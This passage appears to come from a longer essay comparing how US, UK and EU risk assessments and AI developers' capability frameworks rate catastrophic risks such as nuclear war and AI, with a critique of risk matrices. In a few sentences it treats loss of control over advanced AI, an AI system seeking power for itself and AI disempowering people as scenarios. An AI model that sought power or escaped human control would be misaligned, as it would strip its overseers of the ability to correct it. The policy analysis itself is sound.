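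Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a break-even figure isn't evidence about the actual risk, and that the one-tenth reduction attributed to the rule is another guess. A government might also reject a rule because it violates people's rights, without having any view on extinction. If the stakes are large enough, the same arithmetic can justify almost any restriction based on a tiny probability that nobody can disprove. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

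Their argument is convincing against expensive measures that depend on whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%, but much weaker against cheap ones. A government that spends money on cyber defences partly in case AI becomes dangerous has still decided that the danger is worth some expense, so it is relying on some probability even if it doesn't have to specify one.

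## How governments and AI developers assess scenarios without a probability

Officials have to plan for nuclear war and AI even without a reliable probability. They can describe scenarios and sort them into categories such as "significant" or "critical". American and British risk assessments do this, and so do AI developers when they judge how dangerous their own models are. Some categories include a probability, but seldom that of an infinite impact.

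### The US assessment of 2024

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the worst threats to civilization. The Act's definitions are now in the US Code. It defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which excludes a permanent world dictatorship that would qualify under Bostrom's definition. It defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", but sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss.

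The Act lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and "emerging technologies" as examples, but doesn't name AI. It set a December 2023 deadline for the first report and requires another every ten years, a long interval for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

The two agencies asked RAND to do the analysis, and RAND announced the result in an October 2024 newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews published research on six hazards, with AI as the main emerging technology. The Act asked for estimates of likelihood only where they were "reasonably feasible and credible", so the researchers could leave some out.

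The assessment covered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities, such as health and control over one's surroundings. A disaster that killed few people could still count as a catastrophe if it stopped society from functioning. This matters for AI because an AI system could take control away from people without killing them.

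| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | 0.0067% a year | Clear that they happen, weak on when, where and global effects | Constant or falling |
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations | Constant or falling |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Rising |
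| Pandemics | No number | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered diseases | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Rising |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

The two most precise figures are for natural hazards with a long geological record. Over the 30 years the assessment covers, they amount to about a 0.2% chance of a supereruption and a 0.0003% chance of a devastating asteroid impact.

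The entry for nuclear war gives a range of other people's estimates for any nuclear war, however limited. Willis and colleagues write that a war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and that severe ecological damage could cause extinction. The word "could" is consistent with a probability of one in ten as well as with Oman's estimate of one in 100,000.

The summary gives no range for the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, on the grounds that it depends on human decisions about safety and on many other factors. The likelihood of nuclear war also depends on human decisions. By 2024 there were plenty of published estimates for AI, and the researchers could have reported their range with the same warning. Omitting that range makes the two risks look more different than they are, though the evidence on nuclear war is better.

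Willis and colleagues describe two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. It could make other hazards worse, including nuclear war and pandemics, or it could destabilise institutions and disempower people. If a faulty AI program misread radar data and a president launched missiles in response, the disaster would belong under both AI and nuclear war. A list of scenarios can include it under both without harm, but adding the two risks together would count it twice.

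The assessment's advice also has a gap where the two risks overlap. For nuclear war, it lists food stockpiles and plans to keep the government working as ways to improve recovery. For AI, it marks response and recovery "not applicable" because nobody knows what path the disaster would take. But food stockpiles would also help after a nuclear war started by AI.

The assessment also rates how well anyone understands each step from a disaster to its final outcome. Willis and colleagues have high confidence that extinction would be permanent and medium confidence in their knowledge of recovery from catastrophes, which history partly records. They have low confidence in their knowledge of how a catastrophe would lead to collapse or extinction, and of whether a collapsed civilization would recover. Those are the last two factors in the formula for an infinite impact. Willis and colleagues add that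 low confidence doesn't mean low probability.

### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July 2026, covers national emergencies and is drawn from a longer classified assessment. It contains 95 risks and linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

For each risk in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible after discarding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate the chance that it will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two for deliberate attacks, because those threats change faster. They also score its impact in seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. The register sets out the bands used to rate likelihood and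 impact.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The 2026 edition seems to use the same scale for deaths, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" risk, the third band, still means up to 200 deaths.

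The top band for deaths has no upper limit, so an explosion that killed 2,000 people would score 5, the same as a nuclear war that killed 5 billion. The lower bands work well, with each ending at a death toll five times higher than the last. If the scale continued in this way, the top band would be divided into ten. The death of everyone in Britain would then score 11, and the death of everyone on Earth would score 14.

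The lowest likelihood band is also open-ended. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, which is just under 0.2% in any five years if spread evenly. That falls in the lowest band, as do the superforecasters' 0.38% and even a chance of one in a billion. An official using this matrix would therefore plot AI extinction in the same square whichever group was right.

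#### Where nuclear war and AI appear

The register's main nuclear scenario is a limited war between two countries other than the UK, which starts when one wrongly believes the other is about to attack. According to the UK Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, the war would cause catastrophic casualties in the region and famine from fallout and climate effects. Britain would face much higher food prices and possibly large numbers of refugees.

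The 2026 matrix nevertheless gives this war an impact of 4, "significant", and a failure of the water supply a 5, "catastrophic", because officials mainly score harm inside the UK. That is sensible for planning domestic emergency supplies, but it makes the score useless as a measure of global catastrophe.

The likelihood score is more informative. The 2026 matrix puts the war in the 1–5% band, down from 5–25% in 2025. If the band covers five years and the rate held for a century, the chance of at least one such war would be between 18% and 64%, or higher if the band covers two years. Laplace's rule gave 55% for nuclear war of any kind, but the British scenario excludes wars that involve the UK or its allies, including any war between the United States and Russia. The government has in effect published a fairly high estimate of the chance of nuclear war.

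The guide attributes changes in the new edition to new developments, better understanding and the government's own efforts to reduce risks. Readers can't tell from the band which of these lowered the likelihood, or whether the estimate fell from 24% to 2% or from 5.1% to 4.9%.

The public register gives less information about attacks on Britain itself. A footnote in the UK Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* mentions a separate scenario for a nuclear attack, and even the conventional attack's place on the matrix is classified. For some other sensitive risks, officials publish only a group's average scores, which can match none of the risks they assessed. For example, if one attack scores 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, and another scores 3 for impact and 5 for likelihood, the average is a "significant" risk with a 1–5% chance.

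The UK government lists AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens the country. AI is one of 26 such risks in the government's separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) and is not plotted on the matrix. Officials consider the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective for widespread, lasting problems. The 2025 register gives misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples of AI risks, and the 2026 guide adds that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier.

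Loss of control over an advanced AI system doesn't fit well into the division between chronic and acute risks, because it might come after years of growing dependence or within a few days. The guide requires officials to show how chronic risks such as AI make acute emergencies worse. This requirement covers an AI-assisted cyberattack on a power station but not an AI system that seeks power for itself.

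### What AI developers' levels mean

AI developers sort their models by what the models can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three subjects: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and one at the Critical level could open up an unprecedented route. Severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and has no upper limit, like the top band of the British scale.

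OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests to selected customers, and limited access to the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

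The level describes what Astra could enable a malicious user to do. The chance of harm also depends on who can use the model, how many of them want to cause damage, whether the safeguards hold and how well the targets defend themselves. Suppose a company lets 100 vetted people use a Critical model, one user in 10,000 is malicious, and each malicious user has a 50% chance of success. The company should expect 0.005 successful attacks. Now suppose 10 million people use a model at the lower High level, with the same share of malicious users but only a 1% chance that each succeeds. The company should expect ten successful attacks, 2,000 times as many, though each might do less damage.

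Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, including CB-2 for help with novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. A model below a threshold can still be dangerous, and the threshold doesn't indicate how far below it the model is.

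The same level can also reflect different degrees of certainty. In May 2025 Anthropic had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections, but it applied them because it couldn't rule that out. A reader who saw only the level couldn't tell whether it reflected caution or a firm finding.

Capability levels work well as triggers for action. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Engineers can follow this rule whether they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% or 50%. But capability levels relate mainly to Carlsmith's premise about timing, and much less to his later premises.

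### What the EU asks for

European law comes closer to requiring a probability, because the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

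For each risk, a developer must write scenarios in which its model leads to the harm, work out in more detail how they would unfold, and gather evidence such as test results. It must then estimate the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a number, a probability distribution, a position on a matrix or a word.

People can read the same word as very different probabilities. On the scale that British officials use for deliberate threats, "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance, and anything below 5% is a "remote chance". If a developer reported that loss of control was "unlikely" and meant 1%, a British official might prepare for a chance close to one in three. The code makes developers think about probability but doesn't ensure that others can tell what they concluded.

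### The case for categories

Analysts face deep uncertainty when they can't agree on a model or on probabilities for its inputs. Willis and colleagues give two main reasons not to base an assessment on probabilities in that situation.

One reason to assess a scenario without a probability is lack of evidence. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and scientists poorly understand some of the processes behind extreme climate change. The researchers doubt that even structured elicitation would help much with very new risks. The 2022 tournament supports this doubt, since the two sides still disagreed about AI after months of discussion.

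Willis and colleagues' other reason is that probabilities make estimates based on different kinds of evidence look comparable. A table might give both a supereruption and an AI catastrophe a 0.2% chance over 30 years. The first figure would come from geological records and the second from opinion, and a new argument could suddenly change the second tenfold. They think that ranking the hazards by such numbers would hide more information than it revealed.

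Governments and AI developers that assess scenarios without a probability prefer to describe how each disaster would unfold, which parts of the process scientists understand, and where people could intervene. Planners can then test their plans against the description. For example, a country can check whether its food reserves would last through two years without imports without estimating how likely such a disruption is. British planners similarly prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts. A hospital can use the same backup generator whether a storm, sabotage or an AI-assisted cyberattack caused the power cut.

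RAND's argument is weaker where Willis and colleagues say that the true probability of nuclear war is not knowable. That is a good objection to treating an estimate as a measured frequency, but not to treating it as a degree of belief. Their standard would also rule out giving a probability for a presidential election.

Detailed scenarios can also distort judgement. In the AI Impacts survey, naming a specific cause for the disaster doubled the median answer. Someone who reads six vivid descriptions without probabilities may well form their own, less accurate estimates.

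### The case against categories

Categories can't be added together. If each of Baum and colleagues' fourteen scenarios for nuclear war had a 0.19% chance of happening in five years, each would fall in the lowest British band, but the chance of at least one happening would be about 2.6%, two bands higher. An official could move nuclear war up or down the matrix just by changing the number of scenarios it is split into. Categories can't be multiplied either, so "deeply uncertain" can't be used as a step in a chain of conditional probabilities.

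Matrices can also rank risks badly. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Matrices can do worse than chance when rarer events are more severe, which is usually true of disasters.

The British scales avoid much of this problem for ordinary emergencies. Likelihood and deaths both rise about fivefold with each band, so adding the two scores gives a reasonable ranking. The method fails in the top impact band. A 10% chance of 500 deaths (4 for likelihood, 4 for impact) and a 2% chance of 2 million deaths (3 and 5) both score 8, but the first risk has 50 expected deaths and the second has 40,000. More bands at the top would fix this, as would a curve showing how often disasters exceed each death toll.

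Another objection is that nobody can score a category for accuracy unless it has numbers attached, as the British bands do. The 2026 matrix has about twenty entries in the 5–25% band, so if the estimates are right, between one and five of those scenarios should on average happen within the period. If none did over several editions, or if most did, officials would know that something was wrong. A rating of "deeply uncertain" may be honest, but nothing that happens could show that it was a mistake.

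It is also hard to put scenarios into categories without judging their likelihood. RAND's researchers decline to give AI a probability but report that its risk appears to be increasing. These positions are consistent, since someone can have evidence that a risk is growing without being able to estimate its size. But the reported increase is still a claim about likelihood or severity, and readers should be able to ask what supports it. Officials compiling the British register judge likelihood earlier, when they decide which versions of a disaster are too unlikely to consider. They exclude these versions before scoring begins, although these are the ones whose probability an analyst interested in extinction would want to know.

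That choice has mattered before. Until 2023 the register's planning scenario for a pandemic was an illness like influenza, because officials assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other airborne diseases. COVID-19 was a different disease, and the official inquiry into Britain's response later called for a better approach to risk assessment (UK government, *UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response*, 2025). Officials now write several scenarios for some risks, and the pandemic scenario in the 2026 edition is a disease not yet identified.
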